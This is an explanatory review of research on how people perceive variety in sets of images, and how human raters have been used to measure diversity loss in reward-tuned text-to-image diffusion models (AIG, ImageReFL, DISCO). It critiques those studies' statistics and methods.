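Reading five sentences takes time, but people can take in a grid of pictures almost at once. From a brief look, they can estimate the average size, colour or expression of a group of similar things, an ability vision researchers call ensemble perception. In *Mixed emotions*, Haberman, Lee and Whitney (2015) asked whether people can also perceive how much the members of a group differ.

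The experiment with crowds of faces used a loop of 150 faces, made by blending photographs of one person, from happy to sad to angry and back to happy. Observers saw a set of 4 or 16 faces for one second. They then saw a second set and turned a mouse wheel to make its expressions more or less varied, until the two sets seemed equally varied. The average expressions of the two sets differed at random, so observers couldn't succeed by matching the averages.

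Participants matched fairly uniform sets well, but their errors grew with the variance of the set. They appeared to be guessing once the variance reached 180. If the four expressions are evenly spaced, that variance puts neighbouring faces 12 steps apart, so the set spans 36 of the 150 steps. The distance from happy to sad is 50 steps, so these sets could have been much more varied.

Two further experiments tested other explanations. Observers did worse with upside-down faces, which suggests that they were using expressions and not just patterns of light and dark. To check whether people were merely sorting sets into "same" and "different", Haberman and colleagues showed two sets in succession and asked which had more varied expressions. When one set was completely uniform, the variances had to differ by about 46 for observers to reach 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.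 When that set was slightly varied instead, the difference had to be about 60, though with so few observers the two thresholds were not reliably different.

The experiments had three, four and three observers. Small numbers are common in this kind of research, where each person completes hundreds of trials, but so few people provide little evidence of how much people differ. Performance was the same with 16 faces as with four, but the larger sets contained only four different expressions, each shown four times. This result therefore doesn't show that people can judge 16 different faces as easily as four.

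### Biases in perceived variety

People also tend to overestimate variety. In *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), students saw nine circles one after another and judged how much they had varied. They overestimated the variation in both shade and size, most of all when the circles were similar. In the first experiment, students chose between two pictured answers, and even the less varied one was more varied than some of the sets, which could have produced the bias. A later version therefore replaced the pictures with the words "consistent" and "variable", and the overall bias persisted across different ways of answering. The researchers also report earlier work by Witt in which people overestimated the variability of tilted lines by about 50% on average, and a similar bias for dots that appeared all at once.

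The direction of the bias may depend on the material. Konovalova and Pachur (2021), in *The intuitive conceptualization and perception of variance*, cite a classic review that found instead that people tend to underestimate variance.

People mean different things by "variance." Konovalova and Pachur asked 202 people what the variance of a list of numbers meant to them. About 25% described how far the numbers were from one another, 20% how far they were from the average, 20% how many different numbers there were, and 15% the range from lowest to highest. In later experiments, people's judgments followed the statistical variance but also depended on the range and the number of different values. *Ensemble statistics accessed through proxies*, a study in which people compared arrays of circles, likewise proposes that people use the range as a shortcut when they judge how much sizes vary.

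These meanings can conflict in a grid of four images. Suppose one grid has three identical fishermen and a cartoon of a fish, and another has four fishermen who differ slightly in age and dress. The first has the wider range, but the second has more distinct images. Two raters could disagree about which is more varied without either making a mistake, and adding raters wouldn't settle the disagreement.

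### Applying the findings to generated images

None of these experiments used grids of generated images, so applying their results to such grids is an inference. It is safest for severe collapse, because people recognised uniform sets of both sentences and faces, and four near-copies of a generated fisherman should be no harder to notice. It is less safe for distinguishing two fairly varied models. The observers who had to match varied crowds were guessing, though they had one second to look and had to remember what they saw. A rater with two grids side by side and no time limit should do better, but these studies don't show how much better.

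Quality probably affects judgments of variety in images too. If raters mark down variety when quality is poor, they will underrate the base model's variety relative to the tuned model's, because the tuned model's pictures are usually more attractive. The results will then understate the diversity loss, which makes a finding of loss more convincing and a finding of no loss less so. Tevet and Berant's extra question would be easy to add to an image study, but its effect there is untested.

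People's bias towards seeing too much variety would also hide part of the loss of diversity. Comparing two sets doesn't fully cancel the bias, because it is stronger for the more uniform set, which is the tuned model's. It is still unknown whether the bias extends from circles and lines to whole pictures.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that when the texts in a set began with identical words, people tended to disregard the openings and judge the rest, while the automatic score counted the repetition. Someone looking at four pictures with the same golden light might similarly ignore the light and judge only the poses. If so, raters would miss the kind of sameness that reward fine-tuning often produces, unless the question mentioned style. Even then, they might not judge style separately, given that some of the workers mixed up form and content.

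Raters of images also need to know the prompt. If the prompt asks for a fisherman, a grid that includes a lighthouse and a bowl of soup is more varied than a grid of four fishermen, but it contains images that don't match the prompt. Raters can judge pictures more easily than sentences without reading the prompt, so the risk of rewarding irrelevant variety may be greater for images.

The limit of ten items is the finding least likely to apply unchanged to images, because it came from people reading sentences, which they must do one at a time. The face experiment can't provide a replacement limit because it used repeated expressions. Google DeepMind later tested the effect of set size directly with images.

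## Annealed Importance Guidance: raters compare sets from reward-tuned Stable Diffusion

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) showed 36 people pairs of image sets, nine images to a set, and asked which set was more diverse. They had tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL, 2023) using DRaFT, which carries the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. They tuned one copy of each model towards PickScore and another towards HPSv2. Because both models are now old, the study is better evidence about how to test for diversity loss than about how much variety current generators lose.

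The diversity loss was easy to see in Jena and colleagues' samples. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the base version of SDXL varied the pose and background from seed to seed, but the version tuned on PickScore did not. To test a remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), they had raters compare sets made with AIG to sets made with DRaFT alone.

### Why maximising reward favours a single image

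Before proposing the remedy, they prove that collapse is the best possible outcome of training on reward alone. The earlier argument about average ratings used a handful of image types. Their proof covers a continuous range of images. For a fixed prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability density that the generator gives to image $x$, and $r(x)$ the reward for that image. Training without a penalty looks for

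$$\max_p \int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int p(x)\,dx = 1,\quad p(x)\ge 0$$

To handle the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, they introduce a constant $\beta$ (a Lagrange multiplier) and rewrite the quantity to maximise as

$$\int p(x)\,[\,r(x)-\beta\,]\,dx + \beta$$

Where $r(x)$ is below $\beta$, any probability lowers the total, so the best $p(x)$ is 0. Where $r(x)$ is above $\beta$, more probability always raises the total, so $p(x)$ would grow without limit. A solution therefore exists only if $\beta$ equals the highest reward that any image can get, and then all the probability must go to images with exactly that reward. If only one image $x^*$ has it, the result is

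$$p^*(x) = \delta(x - x^*)$$

where $\delta$ stands for a distribution with all its probability at a single point. The generator makes $x^*$ every time.

The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of images, which no real network can do. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this, but they saw severe collapse even though they trained only LoRA weights, a small add-on to the network's own weights. The proof also describes only the end point of training, and it assumes that the reward has a single best image, or at most a few that tie. If images tie, any mixture of them is equally good, so training doesn't favor keeping them all over dropping some.

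The proof also treats each prompt separately. It implies that, at the optimum, a generator would make only one picture of a fisherman and only one of a nurse, but not that the two would share a style.

Jena and colleagues say that the proof applies to any training algorithm, including DPO, which trains directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. This claim is too broad, because DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, and the proof assumes no penalty.

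Clark and colleagues, who had blamed collapse on flaws in the reward, tried randomly disabling more than 95% of the reward model during training, but the outputs still collapsed. The proof explains this failure, because averaging the partly disabled reward over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own best image.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead attributes much of the diversity loss to biases in the reward model, and reports that reducing them improved both human preference scores and diversity. This is compatible with the explanation based on the training objective. The objective can make it optimal to converge on one image, while the reward model's biases affect which image that is and how quickly training moves towards it.

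*GARDO* (2025) describes lower diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking, which usually means exploiting flaws in a reward, though Jena and colleagues use the term for collapse itself. GARDO's penalty curbs the exploitation but doesn't explicitly promote diversity, so the method also strengthens the training signal for good images whose features are far from those of other images. Its training therefore compares outputs with one another.

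The approximations used to pursue an objective are another possible cause. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) studies reward guidance, which steers a model towards high-reward images during generation without retraining it. The target is the base model's distribution with extra weight on high-reward images, which can still be varied. The paper proves that, for simple bell-shaped distributions, a common approximation still leads to reward hacking.

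### Handing over from the base model to the tuned model

Developers already had two ways to keep a tuned model close to its base. One is the KL penalty, whose strength they have to set before training. Each setting that Jena and colleagues tried took four hours on eight H100 processors. The right strength also depended on the model. SDXL produced good images at 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

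The other is LoRA scaling, which multiplies the add-on weights by a number between 0 and 1 after training. A value of 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the fully tuned model. LoRA scaling requires no extra training.

Jena and colleagues object that both methods pull every denoising step towards the base model. Variety needs protecting mainly in the early steps, which determine the composition. Keeping the late steps close to the base model loses some of the improvement from the tuning.

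Jena and colleagues illustrated the difference between early and late steps with a small simulation. They added noise to data with two clusters in 1,000 steps and then removed it. A very noisy point could still end up in either cluster, but a nearly clean one stayed in its original cluster.

AIG therefore uses the base model early and the tuned model late. It needs no further training and works while the generator is making an image:

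1. Start with random noise, at time $t = T$.
2. Run both the base model and the tuned model on the current picture, so that each gives an estimate of how to change it.
3. Take a weighted average of the two estimates. The base model gets all the weight at the start and none at the end.
4. Use the average for one denoising step, and repeat until $t = 0$.

If $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_\theta$ are the estimates from the base and tuned models, the average is

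$$f_{\text{AIG}}(x_t,t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In terms of probabilities, this corresponds to $p_{\text{base}}^{\gamma(t)}\,p_\theta^{\,1-\gamma(t)}$, so a noisy picture has to be reasonably likely under both models whenever both have some weight. The weight on the base model is

$$\gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p$$

where a larger $p$ keeps the base model in charge for longer:

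| Progress from noise to image | Base model's weight, $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One quarter | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Half | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 44% | 76% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jena and colleagues used $p=2$ for their "qualitative studies", which seem to include the user study. With that setting, the base model has more than half the weight for the first 71% of the process.

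Jena and colleagues passed gradients only through the last step during training, but this also changed the early steps because all steps share the same weights. AIG largely undoes that side effect.

The method assumes that every kind of image the base model makes has a similar version with high reward. Jena and colleagues think this usually holds for style. A loosely composed fisherman can become a glossy one in the last few denoising steps. The assumption may not hold if the prompt asks for three fishermen and the base model has already drawn two.

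### Comparing spread without penalising a change of style

Jena and colleagues measured diversity automatically by comparing each tuned model's images with those of its base model. They distrusted the two usual measures, FID and recall, because both get worse if the features of all the images shift together, even when the images are as varied as before. A model that turned a varied set of photographs into an equally varied set of paintings would score badly on both.

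Their alternative, the spectral covariance distance, ignores where the images are in feature space and compares only how widely they are spread. It starts from the covariance matrix of the image features, which records how the features vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the variance along each of the main directions of variation. If $\lambda_1^{(i)}$ and $\lambda_2^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th largest eigenvalues for the two models, the distance is

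$$\mathrm{SCD} = \sum_i \left(\lambda_1^{(i)} - \lambda_2^{(i)}\right)^2$$

Suppose images had only two features, and the base model's variances along the two main directions were 4 and 1. One tuned model moves the average by 3 units without changing the variances. Another halves the standard deviations, which reduces the variances to 1 and 0.25, and leaves the average unchanged.

| Tuned model | FID | Spectral covariance distance |
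|---|---|---|
| Same spread, different average | 9 | 0 |
| Half the spread, same average | 1.25 | 9.56 |

Lower is better for both. FID favours the model that lost variety, and the spectral distance favours the one that kept it.

The spectral distance also has weaknesses. It squares the differences, so it penalizes a model for gaining variety as well as for losing it. The directions with the most variance also dominate the sum, so Jena and colleagues offer a second version that compares logarithms of the eigenvalues.

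A more serious problem is that the measure, like FID, can mix variety within a prompt with differences between prompts. Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts. If they pooled all 2,000 images, as their description suggests, the distance would understate the collapse of a model that always made the same picture for a given prompt.

The researchers compared AIG, the KL penalty and LoRA scaling at many settings, plotting reward against measured diversity. AIG gave the best trade-off for the models tuned on PickScore, but its advantage was smaller for those tuned on HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to do better than the KL penalty on PickScore and worse on HPSv2.

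### The user study

Jena and colleagues ran the user study on the same 40 prompts, complex examples they had hand-picked from the more than 1,600 in PartiPrompts. They also used the same 50 images per prompt and gave every method the same seeds.

A web app picked a prompt and one of the four tuned models at random. It then drew nine of the 50 image numbers, shuffled the order and displayed the sets side by side. Participants answered three questions, on diversity, image quality and match with the prompt. For each question, they could vote for AIG's set or DRaFT's, or call the two equal.

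The 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes in total. Each cell below gives the percentages for AIG, equal and DRaFT, in that order:

| Tuned model | More diverse | Higher quality | Better match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPSv2 | 77 / 21 / 3 | 49 / 35 / 16 | 21 / 65 / 14 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, PickScore | 77 / 16 / 7 | 32 / 45 / 23 | 23 / 60 / 17 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 80 / 13 / 7 | 57 / 19 / 24 | 18 / 63 / 19 |
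| SDXL, PickScore | 87 / 10 / 3 | 58 / 24 / 18 | 35 / 55 / 10 |
| All four combined | 80 / 15 / 5 | 49 / 30 / 20 | 24 / 61 / 15 |

(The middle figure has to be the ties. If it were DRaFT's share, DRaFT would have won easily on prompt match, and Jena and colleagues conclude that AIG sacrificed nothing there.)

The combined row is calculated from the other four. The smallest numbers of comparisons that produce the unrounded percentages are 111, 104, 116 and 120, for a total of 451. At three votes per comparison, that makes 1,353 votes, fewer than the 1,500 reported, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Either way, the study included roughly 450 to 500 comparisons of image sets, or about 13 per participant.

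Participants could vote as often as they liked, and a few voted much more than the rest, so Jena and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weight for each person. AIG's share of the votes on diversity hardly changed, ranging from 76% to 84% across the four tuned models. This shows only that the heavy voters' choices were similar on average to everyone else's, though Jena and colleagues take it as a sign that participants agreed with one another. To measure agreement, several people have to judge the same pair of sets, and two participants would almost never have seen the same pair because there are about 2.5 billion ways to draw nine images from 50.

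### Could raters simply have liked AIG's images more?

AIG won on both quality and diversity, so raters who simply liked its images more may have also favored it on diversity. Tevet and Berant had observed people giving poorly written sets lower diversity ratings, and a similar bias here would have hurt DRaFT. Jena and colleagues describe only instructions for using the app, so participants may not have known to judge quality and diversity separately.

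The totals limit how much this could matter. AIG got 223 of the 451 quality votes, so in the other 228 comparisons participants either saw no difference in quality or preferred DRaFT's images. AIG got 362 diversity votes, and at least 139 of them must have come from those 228 comparisons, even if everyone who preferred AIG's quality also called it more diverse. This means participants noticed a difference in variety even when they didn't think AIG's images were better. DRaFT got only 22 diversity votes in the whole study.

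The clearest case is Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned on PickScore, where AIG won on diversity by 80 votes to 7. It won on quality by only 33 to 24, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Variety could also have influenced the quality votes. DRaFT without any penalty had the highest reward in these experiments, and reward models learn from human preferences, yet participants who saw a difference in quality usually preferred AIG. Perhaps DRaFT had been trained too far. Jena and colleagues describe its images as more cartoonish, even when the prompt asked for a photo. But reward models score images one at a time, while participants saw nine together, so they may have rated DRaFT's quality lower because nine near-copies are dull to look at. Showing other people single images from the same sets would have distinguished these explanations.

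### Missing comparisons

Participants never compared either method with the base model. Their votes show that AIG's sets looked more varied than DRaFT's, and since AIG uses the base model in its early steps, this is indirect evidence that DRaFT had reduced variety. But the votes don't measure how much variety AIG restored. AIG could have won 80% of them by recovering most of what DRaFT had lost, or only enough for people to notice.

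Participants also never saw images made with the KL penalty or LoRA scaling. The claim that AIG gives a better trade-off than those methods therefore depends entirely on automatic scores. (Sorokin and colleagues later compared ImageReFL, their own method, with AIG.)

Jena and colleagues also did not check those scores against the votes, although the prompts and images were the same. Both the votes and the scores show that AIG's images are more varied than DRaFT's, but the result was so lopsided that almost any sensible diversity score would have matched it. The study had about three comparisons for each combination of prompt and tuned model, too few to rank the prompts reliably. As a harder test, though, Jena and colleagues could have calculated a diversity score for each set of nine images that a participant saw, then checked whether the scores differed less within the 67 pairs that people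 called equal than within the other pairs.

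## ImageReFL: asking which row of images is more diverse

Sorokin and colleagues asked 20 people to compare rows of images, one row from a model tuned with ReFL and the other from a model tuned with their own method, ImageReFL. They had seen similar faces and recurring spots of light in the images while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1. As the reward rose, the mean pairwise distance between the images' DINO features fell. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows a similar collapse in a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After tuning on HPSv2, the model produced images with similar visual attributes and scene compositions.

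### Switching models partway through

The first remedy needs no extra training. The base model handles the early denoising steps, which settle composition and pose, and the tuned model takes over for the rest. If $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ are the two models' noise estimates and $t$ counts down from $T$ to 0, the program uses

$$\epsilon(x_t,t,c)=\begin{cases}\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,t,c) & \text{if } t>T'\\[2pt] \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) & \text{if } t\le T'\end{cases}$$

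where $T'$ is the switching point. Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues had proposed the year before, shifts the weight from one model to the other gradually. The switch is abrupt, so each step needs only one of the two models.

Sorokin and colleagues tried nine switching points in a 40-step process. Giving the tuned model more steps generally improved the automatic quality scores and reduced variety, so a user can choose the balance without retraining. In *RefMix*, Kim, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested the same switch on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found the same trade-off.

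The ReFL-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed at least 30 of the 40 steps to make good images, which left the base model only the first ten at most. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that a ReFL-tuned model relies heavily on early changes, and so gets little training in improving an image whose layout is already fixed.

### Training the late steps on real images

ImageReFL, the second remedy, gives the model that practice:

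1. Take a real image $x_0$ with its caption, and add noise up to an intermediate step $t'$.
2. Have the tuned model remove the noise.
3. Score the result with the reward model, and adjust the weights to raise the score, passing the gradient through the last step only.

The noisy starting picture is

$$x_{t'}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t'}}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t'}}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_{t'}$ sets how much of the original remains. Because a good deal of the original layout survives, the model has to earn its reward mostly through finish and detail.

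The model overfitted badly when trained on the reward alone, so Sorokin and colleagues added the ordinary diffusion objective, which trains the model to estimate noise accurately, and made every fourth training step a normal ReFL step. The resulting model could be used for just the last ten generation steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last five on the larger SDXL. The model card for one released version, ControlGenAI's *ImageReFL HPS SD*, recommends the same split, with 30 base-model steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 35 for SDXL.

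The method has a practical drawback because the program needs two full sets of weights. Kim and colleagues avoid this by training a LoRA add-on, which the program can turn off to get the base model back. They also train the tuned model to continue from the base model's early steps, though on generated images instead of real ones. At the same reward as an ordinarily tuned model, theirs had a 12% to 44% higher DINO distance, depending on the task.

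Sorokin and colleagues tested both remedies on two base models and two rewards, which makes four configurations. For each of 400 prompts they generated five images and averaged the DINO distance over all pairs:

| Configuration | ReFL | ReFL with AIG | ReFL with the switch | ImageReFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.172 | 0.231 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.179 | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
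| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 0.153 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.209 |

All three remedies beat plain ReFL by a wide margin. But the switch alone did at least as well as ImageReFL in every configuration, so the extra training added no variety by this measure. It seems to have improved quality instead, since ImageReFL's ImageReward score was higher than the switch's in all four configurations (1.18 against 1.07 in the first, for example).

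The table has no row of scores for the base models, so it doesn't show how much of the lost variety came back.

### The user study

Sorokin and colleagues took captions from the test set of the Human Preference Dataset v2, which has 400 captions. Annotators saw a caption with two rows of images below it. The researchers randomly swapped the rows so that a row's position would not reveal which method produced it, and three people judged each pair.

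Annotators compared two whole rows of images and judged which was more diverse, which matched the text better and which was more visually appealing. For each question, they could choose either row or "no preference". The diversity question included an explanation that diversity meant how far the images in a row "differ from each other in terms of content, colors, composition, and other visual elements".

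This is more guidance than Jena and colleagues describe giving, and it usefully names colour and composition, two things that reward fine-tuning tends to make uniform. Each annotator must still decide how much each kind of difference counts, and Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) later found in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that raters did poorly when the question named no single attribute. The captions also limit what can vary. One caption, "A minimalist portrait of Chloe Grace by Jean Giraud in a comic style", fixes the person and the style, leaving mainly pose, colour and background to vary.

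These are ImageReFL's win rates against plain ReFL:

| Configuration | More diverse | Better match with the text | More appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 74.13% | 56.45% | 73.33% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 77.25% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

Annotators found ImageReFL's rows more diverse in every configuration. ImageReFL also didn't lose on text match (the middle column), which helps rule out the possibility that the extra variety came from images that ignored the prompt.

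Because each row shows a single prompt, the study tests for sameness across seeds. The fault that Sorokin and colleagues first noticed was sameness across prompts. An annotator who worked through many rows might have spotted this, but no question asked about it. A model could do well on these rows and still give every portrait much the same face. (DINO distance has the same blind spot here, since it compares only images from the same prompt.)

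The rows also differed in their use of classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. The base model ran with it and the tuned models ran without it, so ImageReFL's images had guidance in their early steps and plain ReFL's had none. Guidance usually makes images less varied, so this probably worked against ImageReFL.

### How many comparisons, and what happened to the ties

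Sorokin and colleagues report 4,800 votes. Multiplying four configurations by 400 captions and three annotators also gives 4,800, which suggests that one vote is one person's answers to all three questions. But they describe the figure as the total across all the questions. If that is right, each configuration had only about 133 pairs of rows, or fewer if some of the votes concerned AIG.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If each configuration had 400 independent comparisons and no ties, a win rate of 74% would have a 95% margin of about plus or minus four percentage points. With 133 comparisons, the margin would be about seven points. ImageReFL's lead on diversity is larger than either margin.

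The paper doesn't explain how it counted "no preference" answers, so it is unclear what its percentages are out of. The choice can matter a lot. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study and includes the ties. On diversity, its new method got 82% of the votes, the older method got 8%, and 10% were for neither. The new method's win rate is 82% if ties count as losses, 87% if each counts as half a win, and 91% if ties are excluded.

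The ImageReFL win rates may exclude ties. One of them, 56.45%, can't come from 400 comparisons or 1,200 individual votes, even if ties count as half wins. It could come from a smaller total left after dropping ties, such as 175 wins out of 310. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the table doesn't show how often people saw no difference.

The paper also says that the researchers aggregated the three annotators' responses, without saying how. Suppose they took the majority, and each annotator independently picked ImageReFL's row two times in three. The majority would then pick it 74% of the time. Win rates from majorities therefore can't be set directly against those of Jena and colleagues, who counted individual votes. (A majority rule also needs some provision for the case in which one annotator picks each row and the third has no preference.)

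Having three people judge the same pair improves on the AIG study, where two participants almost never saw the same images. Sorokin and colleagues therefore had the data to calculate how often annotators agreed, but they don't report it. Without it, it's unclear whether the 74% means that nearly everyone saw the difference in three quarters of the rows or that annotators often disagreed about the same row.

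A larger gap is that the paper gives no human win rates against AIG. Sorokin and colleagues say that the user study included AIG as a second baseline (under the mistaken name "Artificially-Inspired Guidance") and that ImageReFL beat all baselines on diversity and text match, but their table of win rates covers only plain ReFL. The omission matters more because the automatic scores don't show the same diversity advantage. AIG had the higher DINO distance in three of the four configurations, and Sorokin and colleagues say they chose AIG's setting to match ImageReFL's diversity. If annotators did find ImageReFL more diverse than AIG, that would be an interesting disagreement between human judgments and DINO scores.

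### More diverse, but no more appealing

The first configuration, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on HPSv2.1, is the most informative in the study. Annotators called ImageReFL's rows more diverse 74.0% of the time but more appealing only 45.9%.

People's liking for the images can't explain the diversity votes here, as it might have in the AIG study, where the more varied sets also tended to win on quality. If every comparison had a winner on both questions, ImageReFL's row won on diversity and lost on looks in at least 28% of them. If liking one method's images did affect the diversity votes, it would, if anything, have helped ReFL.

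In the other Stable Diffusion 1.5 configuration, where the reward was PickScore, ImageReFL's rows had a 73.33% win rate on appeal. That was 27 points higher than in the previous configuration, but the win rate on diversity was almost the same, at 74.13%. The two configurations differ in other ways, and the DINO gap was a little smaller with PickScore, so appeal may still have influenced the diversity judgments. That influence can't have been large unless something else cancelled it.

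ImageReFL's 45.9% is too close to an even split to count as a defeat, though. With 400 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 51%, and fewer comparisons would widen it. The two methods were also nearly level on three of the four automatic quality scores. ReFL was ahead on the fourth, HPSv2.1, the reward it had trained on (37.80 against 37.00). If the researchers counted ties as losses for ImageReFL, it could even have won more of these comparisons than it lost, but they presumably didn't, since Sorokin and colleagues list this configuration as the exception to ImageReFL's lead on visual appeal.

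The case shows that asking people which row is more appealing cannot replace asking which is more diverse, even when they can see the whole row. A study with only the appeal question would have found the two methods about equal and missed a difference in diversity that annotators saw in most comparisons.

Tan and colleagues found the same split. They compared models tuned by Flow-GRPO with and without an added reward for variety, and asked 20 volunteers to judge pairs of image sets. On quality, 38% of the votes went to the version with the added reward, 43% to the version without it and 19% to neither. Excluding ties, the version with the added reward got 47%, close to the 45.9% for ImageReFL. The study had only 20 pairs of sets and five votes on each. The 82% on diversity is large enough to be convincing even so, but the quality result shows only that neither version was far ahead.

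The volunteers also chose which set they preferred overall, and the more varied model won by 64% to 16%, although it had no lead on quality. Some volunteers evidently cared about variety for its own sake when they saw several images together. The volunteers were graduate students and researchers who knew the field, so other users might care less.

### Do larger DINO gaps bring more votes?

Since Sorokin and colleagues measured DINO distance for both methods, it's possible to check whether annotators favoured ImageReFL most where DINO found the biggest difference. Here the gap is ImageReFL's DINO distance minus plain ReFL's:

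| Configuration | DINO gap | Diversity win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.087 | 77.25% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 0.058 | 68.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.048 | 74.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.037 | 74.13% |

The configuration with the largest DINO gap also has the highest win rate, but the one with the second-largest gap has the lowest. The four configurations form six pairs, and ordering each pair by DINO gap matches the votes in three of them, the average expected from chance. Using the percentage increase in DINO distance instead of the absolute gap doesn't change how the configurations rank.

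This is very thin evidence against DINO. The win rates for the two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ by 0.13 points, or about half a comparison in 400, so one changed answer could reverse their order and bring DINO's score to four pairs out of six. Even with 400 comparisons per configuration, chance could easily produce every difference except the one between the two SDXL models, which DINO ranks correctly. With 133 comparisons per configuration, none of the differences would be clear.

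A perfect match wouldn't have proved much either. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so an unrelated measure would match the votes perfectly one time in 24, and the paper reports several measures. Jena and colleagues' covariance distance, computed here against real photographs, orders five of the six pairs correctly. On the appeal question, the ImageReward gaps put all four configurations in the right order. With so few points and so many scores, some were bound to fit well, so these results are not a good reason to prefer either measure to DINO.

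A mismatch is also to be expected even if DINO and the annotators agreed about every row, because the DINO gap measures how much more varied one method's rows are on average, while the win rate measures how often they are more varied. A method whose rows were more varied by 0.03 on every prompt would win every comparison. A method that was ahead by 0.30 on a tenth of the prompts and tied on the rest would have the same average gap, but would win only 55% of comparisons if ties were split evenly.

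A better test would be to calculate which row had the greater DINO distance in each pair that annotators judged, then check whether people chose that row. This would give hundreds of data points instead of the four in the published tables, and it would need no new votes. More votes per pair would also help. *It's Never Too Late* (2026), a study of variety in models without reward fine-tuning, collected ten votes for each pair of four-image grids. That is enough to estimate a win rate for every prompt and see whether it rises with the gap in the automatic score.

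## DISCO: checking a measure of repeated faces against raters

In *DisCo*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared an automatic score with people's choices image by image instead of relying on averages for whole models. They studied repeated faces; for example, a generator asked for five people on a beach may give two or three of them the same face. Flux, a flow matching model from 2024, repeated faces in more than half of the test pictures, which showed two to seven people.

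Repeated faces are a form of collapse, because the generator draws the same few people when it could draw many different ones. Flux already had this fault before Borse and colleagues trained it, so their study doesn't measure a drop in diversity from the base model. They used reward fine-tuning to fix it, with a method called DISCO that makes variety part of the reward.

### Rewards within one image and across a group

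DISCO uses face embeddings to test whether two faces look like the same person. The detector RetinaFace finds the faces in an image, and the face-recognition network ArcFace turns each one into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. ArcFace is trained to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person and dissimilar embeddings to photographs of different people. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

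The reward has four terms, and three of them concern one image at a time. The first falls as the two most similar faces in the image become more alike. Borse and colleagues also tried averaging over all pairs of faces, but this left more duplicates. A picture of seven people has 21 pairs, so one pair of near-identical faces barely changes the average.

The count term rewards drawing the number of people requested in the prompt. Without it, the model could avoid repeating a face by leaving people out, and in one example it drew five people instead of seven. The quality term is the score from HPSv3, a reward model. Without that term, the model sometimes arranged faces in an unnatural grid.

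The fourth term concerns a group of images. DISCO builds on Flow-GRPO, but its group term makes each image's reward depend on the other images generated for the same prompt. If $S_G$ is the average similarity over all pairs of faces in the group, and $S_{G-i}$ is the same average without image $i$, the term is

$$r_{\text{group}}(i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda\Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = S_G - S_{G-i}$$

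where $\lambda$ sets how sharply the reward responds. Suppose three images each show one fisherman, two of them have identical faces, and the third face has a similarity of 0 to both. The average similarity is 1/3. Removing one of the twins lowers it to 0, and removing the third man raises it to 1. With $\lambda=1$, each twin gets a reward of 0.42 and the third man gets 0.66, so training favours the unusual face.

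The within-image face term has a weight of 0.5, and the group term has a weight of 0.1. Training starts mostly with prompts for two to four people and gradually adds prompts for more people.

### Unique Face Accuracy and the results

Unique Face Accuracy (UFA) is the percentage of images in which no two faces have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more. An image with only one detected face passes automatically, so UFA should be read alongside count accuracy. Images of large groups are also much less likely to pass because they contain more pairs of faces. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of matching, 95% of images of two people would pass, but only 34% of images of seven.

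Borse and colleagues used Global Identity Spread (GIS) to compare faces across images, which UFA doesn't do. They pooled the faces from many images, clustered the matching ones, and divided the number of clusters by the number of people requested. On 1,200 test prompts, DISCO raised Flux's UFA from 48.2% to 98.6%, its GIS from 50.5% to 98.3%, and its share of images with the right number of people from 70.8% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 85.1% on UFA and 89.8% on GIS.

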